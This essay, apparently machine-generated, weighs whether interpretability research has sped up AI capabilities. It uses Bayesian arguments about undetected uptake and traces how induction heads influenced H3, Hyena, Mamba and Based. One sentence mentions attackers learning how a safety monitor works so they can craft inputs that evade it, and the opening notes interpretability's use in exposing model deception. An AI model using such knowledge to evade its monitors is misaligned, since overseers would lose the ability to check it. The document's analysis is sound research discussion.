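# What unobserved uptake can show about the capability risk of interpretability research

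## The claim that interpretability has not advanced capabilities

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by an automatic training process. As a result, the people who build a network usually cannot say how it reaches a given answer. Interpretability researchers record which components respond to which inputs, alter or delete components to see how the network's behaviour changes, and try to describe what each one contributes. In the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, they try to find the actual algorithm that the network has learned. Much of this work is done for safety, in the hope that it will expose deception or other dangerous tendencies that a model's answers do not reveal.

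Understanding how AI systems work can also help people build more capable ones. A capability spillover occurs when research with another purpose makes AI systems more capable, or makes the same capability cheaper to produce. People who fear that AI is advancing too fast count this as a harm. Some researchers think interpretability carries little risk of spillover. Their main evidence is that, after years of published work, nobody can point to a major capability gain that came from it. Others dispute that claim, or accept it but deny that it proves much.

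### Transformers, attention heads and circuits

Most of the argument concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

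Within a layer, one component processes each token's vector separately. The other, attention, moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token *i* a head computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point in the text, and converts the results into weights that add up to one:

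aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. The queries and keys determine which earlier tokens matter, and the values determine what information the head copies from them. The head compares each token with every earlier token, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

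A circuit is a set of connected components in a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit contains induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

In an April 2023 post on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways such research might advance capabilities. First, an attempt to make a network easier to interpret might directly make it more capable, though they knew of no case. Second, a finding might give someone else an idea. For example, the designers of H3, an architecture that largely replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, cited the work on induction heads as motivation. Third, interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development without producing a new architecture, because a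 developer who can see whether a model has learned a concept can adjust its training sooner.

### The inference and its premises

People rarely write the reassuring argument out in full. Its parts are these:

1. Nobody knows of a major capability gain that came from interpretability research.
2. If there had been one, we would know.
3. So there has been none.
4. So publishing more interpretability research carries little risk of advancing capabilities.

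The third statement follows from the first two and loses its support if either is false. The second usually goes unstated, and it concerns laboratories and citation habits more than neural networks.

The fourth statement is about the future, so it follows from the third only if future interpretability research resembles past research in whatever respect kept the past research harmless. A person could therefore accept the first three statements and still reject the fourth.

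### Who has said what

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding how neural networks work inside. In November 2019 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) summarised Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah joined the discussion in the comments. Olah was not very worried that interpretability would advance capabilities, because he thought designing models from an understanding of their parts was a long way from matching ordinary machine learning combined with neural architecture search (the automated trial of many network designs). He therefore expected significant returns on interpretability before any acceleration of capabilities.

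This is a conditional forecast about the order of events. Olah added that he would be more cautious if interpretability seemed to be speeding up capabilities at the current margin. He did not rule out spillover, and named a small possible success concerning image artifacts. If the gap between principled design and trial and error closed, the forecast would lose its basis, whatever the record up to then.

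Hubinger also defended the research with an argument that doesn't depend on its track record. In another commenter's summary, which Hubinger accepted, transparency work either has no real impact on the field, and so does not increase capabilities, or moves the field towards understanding what it builds, which is good for safety. Hubinger conceded that building systems we understand might be the faster route to advanced AI, but thought it would still be a gain if the fastest path became a safer one. The commenter worried about a middle case, in which designers understand enough to build something powerful but too little to make it reliable. That worry seems to me harder to dismiss, but the track record can only help us tell whether a spillover has occurred, not whether one would be bad.

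The most direct statement of this claim came in 2023, in the comments on *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, a post by the safety researcher Nate Soares on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that interpretability and capabilities research are hard to separate, because good interpretability tools are debugging tools, which speed up development. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who posts there as Dan H, asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. Hendrycks wrote that the track record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning side effects on the pace of AI. Someone answered with Hyena, a successor to H3 whose paper also cites the induction heads work, and which might allow much longer texts if it worked as claimed. That example shows some influence, but not the decisive influence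 on the state of the art that Hendrycks had asked for.

Hendrycks also proposed separating the two kinds of research by measuring a model's general capabilities and its safety before and after an intervention to see which scores change. This works for a training method or a filter, but much less well for a discovery about how attention heads cooperate, which changes no score by itself. The concern is what another team might build from the discovery two years later, which a before-and-after test on the original model cannot detect.

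Hobbhahn and Chan were more guarded. Chan wrote in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post about H3, that alarm on Twitter over H3 started the conversation behind their own post. They gave no general verdict on publishing. They thought the decision depends on how much a piece of work helps alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) relative to how much it could help capabilities. They considered foundational insights the riskiest because these can change architectures or training methods. Detection techniques such as probing, which reads information from a network's internal activity, seemed safer to them, and they thought another example of a known kind of circuit carried very little risk.

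A researcher can send a private document to a few trusted people, post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put out a preprint, or submit to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan wanted work with high potential to advance capabilities to start with the smallest audience, since nobody can take back an idea once it is public. They weighed this against the benefits of openness, which lets more people build on the work and improves it through criticism.

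They came close to accepting the first premise about the past record. They wrote that most capability advances had come from high-level insight plus trial and error, and that very few had depended on studies of particular networks, apart from two papers that drew on induction heads. But they declined to project this forward, because the lack of gains might only mean that interpretability was still too far behind the state of the art to be useful. They also expected impact to be heavy-tailed, with a handful of findings accounting for most of it, so five harmless minor publications would be weak evidence that a major one would be harmless.

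Several of the researchers whose opinions they printed agreed about the cause. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought the field had so far had little impact on capabilities or alignment, mostly because it was not yet good at its job. A contributor named Lucius defined useful understanding as the ability to write a language model by hand, without numerical optimisation, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Lucius expected insight of that depth to carry a high risk of large capability improvements. If they are right, interpretability has had little effect on capabilities because its tools are weak, and that record is the poorest guide to the research that safety advocates most want to see succeed. Nanda still favoured publishing, because he valued a large and open field more than he feared the spillover. His position is coherent and does not use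 the four-step inference.

Later reviews of the field have not settled the matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to mitigate the downside risks of interpretability research as an unsolved problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) argues that dual use is a reason for responsible deployment and evaluation but does not justify restricting the research. However, the danger it mainly addresses is attackers who learn how a safety monitor works and craft inputs to evade it, so agreeing with its conclusion does not require a view on whether interpretability speeds up AI progress.

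### What counts as interpretability

Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, disputes the first premise in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which defends the field against its doubters. He says it is unfair to complain that interpretability is not leading to improvements, and that one could create a very long list of improvements it has led to. His examples go back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's outputs to their causes and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. He adds that induction heads led to better alternatives to attention, that causal analysis improved the steering of language models, and that the discovery of register tokens improved transformers for images.

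The ImageNet case is especially awkward for Hendrycks because an interpretability method was credited for a record score on ImageNet, and Hendrycks has elsewhere called ImageNet accuracy the main measure of general capability in vision. Hendrycks could reply that the method's influence was not decisive, or that a result from 2013 is weak evidence about language models. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim.

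Potts defines interpretability even more broadly, counting informal analysis mixed with intuition. He argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His examples include the study of attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, and of positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the text for a transformer. On his account, researchers found the limits of early positional encodings by studying the model and its learned representations, and the better encodings that followed helped make today's very long inputs possible.

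If positional encodings count as a product of interpretability, the first premise is false, since leading models depend on them. But Potts covers this history in a few sentences and does not trace which study of a model's internals led to which scheme. A designer can also find a better encoding by reasoning about the mathematics and checking benchmark scores, which is good engineering but not interpretability in any useful sense. If the definition included all careful analysis, interpretability could hardly have failed to advance capabilities.

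By contrast, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability narrowly, as the search for the specific neurons and circuits behind what a model does. That definition excludes most of Potts's list and leaves induction heads as the main item. The narrow reading suits a researcher deciding whether to publish a newly found circuit, because earlier circuits are the most relevant comparison, but there are few of them. The broad reading supplies many more cases, but most resemble the new circuit only loosely.

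Potts wants the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models and cites past improvements as a point in its favour, but someone worried about spillover would count those same improvements as the harm. He also thinks interpretability has not come close to achieving its safety goals, which is roughly the reverse of the record that Hendrycks described in 2023.

### Four meanings of uptake

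Part of the disagreement comes from the word "uptake", the use of an interpretability finding in building or training a more capable model. People apply it, or some equivalent, to at least four different situations:

- Researchers credit a finding as inspiration. A citation or an author's word is enough to establish this, and H3 and Hyena both qualify.
- Researchers use the finding in a small or experimental model and the model improves. Published experiments can show it, though they leave open whether the gain survives in larger models.
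- A company uses the finding in a leading model. Outsiders learn of this only if the company says so or releases something they can inspect.
- The finding makes a counterfactual difference, so that without it the gain would have come later or never. To establish this, one has to judge what engineers would otherwise have tried.

Chan's comment on H3 depends on these differences. He granted that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or persisted as models grew. He linked this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's thesis that scaling up simple methods works better than building human knowledge into a system. When asked in the same thread which additions to neural networks had lasted, besides attention itself, a commenter listed residual connections, layer normalisation and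 improved positional encodings. Improved positional encodings are also Potts's example, so the two sides agree that they lasted but disagree about whether interpretability produced them.

Chan did not treat the H3 case as strong evidence in either direction. He noted that because so few capability ideas last, each case provides very little evidence, but that a single lasting idea could matter a great deal.

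The four situations are also not successive stages. A company can adopt a finding without crediting it, and a much-cited finding can make no difference because someone else was about to reach the same result by trial and error. Hendrycks's challenge asked for the third and fourth together, a state-of-the-art advance and a decisive influence, while most of Potts's examples establish the first or second. The premise that "we would know" is plausible for citations and small experiments, which are public almost by definition. It is much less plausible for a training decision inside a company that publishes neither its methods nor its weights, and even full disclosure of the method would not reveal how long the company's engineers would have taken to find it unaided.

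## How much silence should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the reassuring argument depends on the probability that outsiders would know of a major gain.

Take a single interpretability finding. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks for signs of uptake, that a laboratory has used the finding to build or train a more capable model. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that such a use, if it happened, would be visible to outsiders by now. (This d has nothing to do with the vector length in the attention formula.) Now suppose outsiders look and see nothing. Either a laboratory used the finding and nobody outside noticed, which has probability p(1 − d), or no laboratory used it, which has probability 1 − p. If nobody ever credits a finding falsely, silence has no other source, so

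P(used | silence) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose laboratories used 200 of 1,000 findings, so p = 0.2. If d = 0.5, the search detects half of those uses. That leaves 900 silent findings, of which 100, or 11%, are in use. If d = 0.9, only 20 of 820 silent findings are in use, about 2%. If d = 0.1, the figure is 180 of 980, or 18%, so the search has barely changed the initial estimate of 20%.

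| Probability of use before looking | After silence, d = 0.9 | After silence, d = 0.5 | After silence, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Silence multiplies the odds of use by 1 − d, whatever they were before, so two people who disagree about p can still agree on the factor by which silence should lower their odds.

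Silence is some evidence against use so long as d is above zero, so the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan using fossils. He asked whether, if finding a fossil intermediate between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor, failing to find one is evidence against shared ancestry or only reflects a patchy fossil record. He used the Law of Likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For uptake, silence has probability 1 if no laboratory used the finding and 1 − d if one did. The ratio in favour of non-use is therefore 10 when d = 0.9 but only about 1.1 when d = 0.1.

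Brewer does not accept a purely probabilistic treatment. *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* attacks the view that absence counts when researchers had strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the deep past rarely have such expectations, yet they appeal to missing evidence anyway. Brewer thinks they are right to, because the appeal helps them structure their investigation of auxiliary hypotheses. The formula above avoids part of this objection because it has no threshold and gives silence a little weight even when d is low. Brewer's practical advice still fits the uptake debate well. The auxiliary hypothesis here concerns disclosure, so anyone who cites the silence should explain how a use would have come to light.

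A low d leaves the probability of uptake close to p, whatever p was based on, so it does not make uptake likely either. Someone who thinks that only one finding in fifty helps build a better model should still think, after an almost uninformative silence, that about 98% of findings had no such effect. That view may well be reasonable, but it rests on a prior belief about how engineering works, and the track record adds almost no support.

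### The links between a use and its discovery

Few people have a direct sense of d, and it is easier to judge in pieces. For outsiders to learn of a use through a company's own publications, several things have to go right. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates, and each is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded:

- enough time has passed for the finding to reach a released model: 0.6
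- the company discloses the method: 0.4
- the company credits the interpretability finding as its source: 0.5
- outsiders notice the credit and understand what it means: 0.8

The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.096. Although none of the four factors is extreme, outsiders would miss about nine uses in ten. With p = 0.2, silence lowers the probability of use only to 0.18. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, and to reach d = 0.9 the four factors would have to average about 0.97.

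Which delays count toward d depends on what p means. Adoption can take years, and a company may then take months more to release the model. If p is the probability that a laboratory ever uses the finding, including in the future, both delays count. If p is the probability that a laboratory has already used it, only the wait between use and release counts. A researcher deciding whether to publish cares about the wider meaning, and under that meaning silence is the weakest evidence when the finding is recent, because little time has passed.

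The chain also assumes a single route to discovery. Open weights (parameters that anyone can download) sometimes let outsiders see a design choice that the company never explained. If that second route independently had a 0.3 chance of revealing a use, d would rise from 0.096 to 1 − 0.904 × 0.7 = 0.37, and silence would lower the probability of use from 0.2 to 0.14. On these numbers, full disclosure in the company's papers would raise d only to 0.24.

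Epidemiologists have put real figures on a chain of this kind. In *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) asked how confident Australia could be that it was free of polio after years of surveillance without a case. This surveillance can detect an infection only if it causes sudden paralysis, which happens in around 1% of infections or fewer. Someone must then notify the authorities, doctors must collect adequate stool samples in time, and the laboratory test must come back positive. The laboratory test is the most reliable step, at about 97%.

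Across the whole population, this gave an 8.2% chance per month of detecting the virus if it infected one person in 100,000, and 0.9% if it infected one in a million. Starting from even odds, the same five years of negative results gave a 96.9% probability that the population was free of infection at the higher prevalence, but only 56.5% at the lower. Similarly, five years without observed uptake could be strong evidence against widespread use of interpretability findings but very little evidence against one or two isolated uses.

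Unlike the simple formula, those polio figures give less weight to older evidence. Watkins and colleagues made this adjustment because the virus can arrive from abroad after any month of clean results. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which estimates the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of the tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis*, makes a similar adjustment. Its basic equation is the one above, rearranged to give the probability of absence, and before each new year it factors in the chance that the parasite has arrived. A laboratory can likewise pick up an old finding at any time, so past silence becomes weaker evidence as it ages. If silence has reduced the probability of use to 0.111, and there is a 5% chance of adoption in the following year, the probability at the start of the next search is 0.111 + 0.05 − 0.111 × 0.05, or about 0.16.

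### How ecologists estimate what they miss

Ecologists have a way to measure detection instead of guessing at it. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, start from the fact that a surveyor who fails to find a species at a site may simply have missed it. If p is the probability that the species lives there and d is the chance of detecting it on one visit, then five visits without a sighting have probability

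p(1 − d)⁵ + (1 − p)

The first part covers the case where the species was present but missed on all five visits, and the second covers the case where it was absent. With one visit instead of five, the whole expression is the denominator of the uptake formula.

Repeated visits make it possible to estimate d. If surveyors find toads at a site on only the second and fourth of five visits, and the population stayed put, then they missed it on the other three. Counting such misses over many sites shows how often surveyors overlook a species that is present. The paper tests the method on records from volunteers who listened for calling frogs and toads around Washington and Baltimore in 2000. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, but the model estimated that toads were present at about 49%. They heard spring peepers, which are small frogs, at 83% of sites, and the estimate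 was 85%, so there was almost nothing to correct. Silence was a more reliable sign of absence for peepers than for toads, even at the same sites.

Research on uptake has no real equivalent of the second visit. The closest would be a set of uses revealed by a route the company did not control, such as released weights or a former employee's account. One could then count how many of these the company had itself disclosed. The sample would be small and probably unrepresentative, but it would provide some evidence about d. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when detection falls below about 0.15 per visit and there are fewer than seven visits, because it is then hard to use the model to distinguish a species that is absent from one that surveyors missed. The illustrative chain above is well below both thresholds, with d = 0.096 and roughly one visit.

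Their method also assumes that nobody records a species where it does not live. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) notes that ecologists have paid less attention to this error than to missed detections. In the uptake debate, the corresponding error is a credit without a real use, perhaps because researchers cite a well-known finding to make a new design look better motivated. Suppose an unused finding has a 10% chance of attracting such a credit, with p = 0.2 and d = 0.5. The probability of use after silence is then 0.12 instead of 0.11, a negligible change, but false credits matter much more when a credit is visible. Without them, a credit would prove use. With them, the probability of real use is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.08), or 56%, so a citation alone does not prove spillover.

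### Many silent findings

The case for reassurance is that no major uptake has been observed across the whole field. A long run of silence should be stronger evidence than silence about one finding.

Medicine has a standard tool for this situation, the "rule of three", which J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand set out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives the derivation. If the event has probability r, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper bound is the r for which this chance is 5%, so (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which makes r close to 3/n. Even at n = 20, the approximation gives 15%, compared with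 an exact value of 14%.

Under this rule, many clean records are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients per 10,000. The new one had caused none in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, so the record could not show that the new agent was even equally safe. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a true rate from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100.

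Let r be the share of interpretability findings that laboratories use, and d the probability that outsiders detect a use. If 30 independent findings show no sign of use and detection is perfect, the 95% upper limit on r is 3/30, or 10%. When detection is imperfect, outsiders see uses at the rate rd, so for n findings the limit on rd is 3/n and the limit on r is 3/(nd). With 30 findings, the limit on r is 33% at d = 0.3 and about 100% at the illustrative d = 0.096. At that lower value, even if laboratories had used all 30 findings, outsiders would have had roughly a 5% chance of seeing no use.

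These are upper limits, not best guesses. With perfect detection and a prior that treats every value of r as equally likely, the expected rate after 30 silent findings is 1/32, about 3%. Winkler and colleagues stress how much the choice of prior matters when the count is zero. With 20 trials, priors that are all supposed to express ignorance give 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 13%. For the contrast agent, a prior centred on the known risk of the old agent lowered the limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. Conclusions drawn from the silence of a few dozen findings therefore depend largely on the prior, even when it is unstated.

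The upper limit is also not always the cautious choice. One of the three authors had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper limit as the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using their best estimate of the rate, it was 5.3%, so the supposedly conservative figure understated the danger to her. A researcher who withholds a safety tool because the upper limit on spillover looks alarming could make a similar error, by being careful about one risk at the expense of another.

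### When secrecy covers every finding at once

The rule of three applies only to independent trials. Thirty patients' reactions to a drug are close to independent, but thirty findings available to a few competing companies may not be. If a company has a policy of keeping its training methods secret, it hides all its uses of the findings, so each additional finding with no reported use adds no new evidence.

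Compare two hypotheses: laboratories used all n of a set of findings, or they used none. Suppose there is a probability q that secrecy hides every use, and that otherwise each use has an independent chance d of coming to light. Then

P(silence | all used) = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term approaches zero and the first stays constant. With q = 0.2 and d = 0.5, the probability of silence is 0.6 for one finding, 0.225 for five and 0.2 for thirty. Under independence, the probability for thirty would be less than one in a billion. Someone who started with a 20% belief in widespread use could never get below about 5% by counting silent findings. With q = 0.5, the floor is 11%, the same belief they would reach after one silent finding under independence with d = 0.5.

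The rule of three performs worse. It excludes rates that would make total silence less than 5% likely. If q is above 0.05, silence is at least 5% likely even at a rate of 100%, so the rule gives no upper limit.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied the same weakness in unanimous evidence. In their main example, every witness picks the same suspect out of a police line-up. If the witnesses err independently, a dozen identifications look overwhelming. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the police ran the line-up badly and steered every witness towards the suspect. Then, starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Past a certain point, more agreement even lowers it, because honest witnesses sometimes make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up.

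Silence about uptake doesn't have that last property. Laboratories that used nothing would be silent whether or not they were secretive, so further silence never makes use more likely, though it eventually stops making use less likely. Gunn and colleagues show that even a small chance of a shared failure can limit how strong the evidence gets. Here the shared failure is blanket secrecy, and 1% would be a very optimistic figure for its probability among companies that compete in the same market and have similar reasons to keep their methods to themselves. Open weights loosen the limit for design choices that outsiders can read from a model's architecture, but not for decisions about training data, most of which leave no such trace.

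### Rare gains that would matter a great deal

Everything so far concerns the probability of a use, but people who worry about spillover care at least as much about the size of its effect. Chan's remark that each case carries little signal but a single lasting advance could matter greatly reflects this concern.

A made-up comparison shows why the two halves of the remark belong together. In one line of research, every finding yields a capability gain of 1 unit. In another, each finding has a 1% chance of yielding 100 units and otherwise yields nothing, so the average gain is the same. With perfect detection, a single silent finding would rule out the steady gains of the first line. The rare, large gains of the second would still produce 30 silent findings in a row 74% of the time, or 91% of the time if d were 0.3. Someone who initially thought rare, large gains and no gains at all were equally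 likely would still give rare, large gains a probability of 43% after 30 silent findings under perfect detection. Their expected gain per finding would fall only from 0.5 units to 0.43.

Lowering the 95% upper limit on the rate of such successes to one in a hundred would take 300 findings with no observed uptake if every success were detected, or 1,000 if the chance of detecting each one (d) were 0.3. The findings would also have to be comparable, and papers on familiar kinds of circuit don't show what a foundational discovery would do.

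If successes are as rare as Chan suggests, the typical publication is harmless, and a researcher with a modest result has little reason to withhold it.

The detection rate d probably also changes with the size of the gain. A large gain makes discovery more likely because it attracts attention, competitors try to work out where it came from, and employees who know the answer change jobs. But developers also have the most reason to keep the source of a large gain secret, and outsiders can watch a model improve sharply without being able to tell which of a hundred changes was responsible. Academics who draw on an interpretability paper for a small experimental model have every reason to credit it. A detection rate estimated from cases like theirs could be far too high for a large gain that a developer wants to keep secret, which is the case that would matter most.

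## Induction heads and the search for alternatives to attention

Few interpretability findings can be traced as far through public work as induction heads. Academic researchers credited the work in a series of designs meant to replace attention with something that takes less compute, and relatives of those designs now run inside large released models. We can therefore check how much these credits show about the work's influence, and at what point they stop.

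### What an induction head does

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later the word "Harry" comes up again. Treating each word as one token, two attention heads in different layers cooperate to predict "Potter":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector for "Potter" now also records that "Harry" preceded it.
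2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harry" forms a query that matches any token preceded by "Harry". The key for "Potter" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The head copies "Potter" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

Induction heads follow the general rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], which works for almost any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training. The rule needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens being compared, and the vector for "Potter" doesn't show which token came before it until a head in an earlier layer adds that information.

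Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. They measured this ability as the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to roughly 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and models with one layer, which cannot form them, showed no such jump.

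Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the team also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key became a blend of its own token's key and the previous one:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" replaces the previous-token head, so one layer should now be enough. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The team also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In the models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

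The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments at full scale and relied on correlations and examples, such as a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German. But people designing architectures that use less compute only needed to know that looking things up earlier in the text was one of the skills that made attention valuable.

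### State space models and H3

A state space model reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state. In its basic form, with input xₜ, state hₜ and output yₜ,

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ  and  yₜ = C·hₜ

A sets how the old state carries over, B sets what enters the state, and C sets what the model reads out. Producing another token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas a transformer must store and read a key and a value for every earlier token. If A, B and C are the same at every step, each output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs so far, with weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. This sum is a convolution, which computers can calculate for all positions at once in time that grows only slightly faster than the length of the text.

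These models did well on audio but badly on language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which they said were inspired by the work of Olsson and colleagues. In the induction task, the model is given a special marker followed by a token, and must output that token when the marker appears again. In associative recall, it is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both tasks. On induction, the existing state space model S4D scored 36%, and Gated State Spaces (GSS), a state space model designed for language, scored 7%. On associative recall, S4D scored 86% and GSS 78%, but their scores fell to 20% and 27% on a harder version reported in the blog post *H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023).

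The H3 layer supplies the missing skill with two state space models, one inside the other:

output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and the multiplications are element by element. The shift model stores the last few tokens, so multiplying its output by V passes a value on only if the right key came just before it. The diagonal model keeps that value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q outputs it when the key appears again. The shift model plays much the same role as the previous-token head.

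H3 scored at least 99.8% on both original tasks. To test it on real text, Fu and colleagues compared perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. All the models had about 125 million parameters:

| Layer type | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

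An ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 20.6. H3 alone was 0.4 worse, and the hybrid with two attention layers was 1.0 better, which was the result that attracted the most notice. But GSS, which failed the induction task, also beat the transformer by 0.8 when given two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, and H3's new design added only 0.2. The design made a much larger difference without attention, where H3 beat GSS by 3 points. The largest hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, slightly outperformed GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7.

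### Hyena, Mamba and Based

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) followed two months later. Its model, Hyena, kept H3's alternation of multiplication and long convolution but allowed any number of rounds, and used a small neural network to generate the convolution's weights. The researchers described their test tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, citing induction heads and work on grokking, a sudden late improvement during training. Hyena scored 97% on recall over 131,000 tokens, while H3 scored under 1%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a GPT-style transformer's perplexity with about a fifth less training compute.

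These comparisons looked less favourable to the alternatives in December 2023, when Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) published *Zoology*. They trained 17 models on the same data and used a stronger transformer recipe as the baseline. At around 360 million parameters, attention reached a perplexity of 9.4, Hyena 10.1 and H3 10.4. On average, 82% of the gap between attention and the alternatives came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase, although these tokens made up only 6.4% of the text. A 70-million-parameter transformer predicted them better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

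Recall did matter as much as the interpretability work suggested, but the recall test that H3 and Hyena had passed was too easy. Each text in that toy test contained one query, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many lookups at varying distances. *Zoology* introduced a harder test, multi-query associative recall, and showed that models whose convolution weights do not depend on the input are inefficient at it.

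Gu and Dao (2023) attacked the same weakness in *Mamba*, which appeared that same month. Their change was to let B, C and the step size that controls the state's updates depend on the current token. In the simplest case the update becomes

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + gₜ·xₜ

where the model computes gₜ, between 0 and 1, from the token itself. Near 0 it ignores the token, and near 1 it overwrites its memory. Because the weights now vary, the convolution shortcut no longer works, so Gu and Dao wrote an algorithm suited to the memory of graphics chips. They motivated the design with two toy tasks, one of them named after induction heads. After training on texts of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction task at over a million tokens, while no other design they tried managed more than twice its training length. On language it matched a strong transformer recipe at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

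Based, from Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, combines two cheap forms of attention. Linear attention replaces the exponential exp(q·k) with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a fixed function. The model can then add each φ(k)v to a running total, which has a fixed size, and does not need to keep every key. This is too imprecise for exact comparisons between neighbouring tokens, so Based adds ordinary attention over a window of about 64 tokens. The results at 1.3 billion parameters show why perplexity alone can mislead:

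| Model | Perplexity | Score on FDA, an information-retrieval test | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73% | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24% | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 13% | 25.7 |

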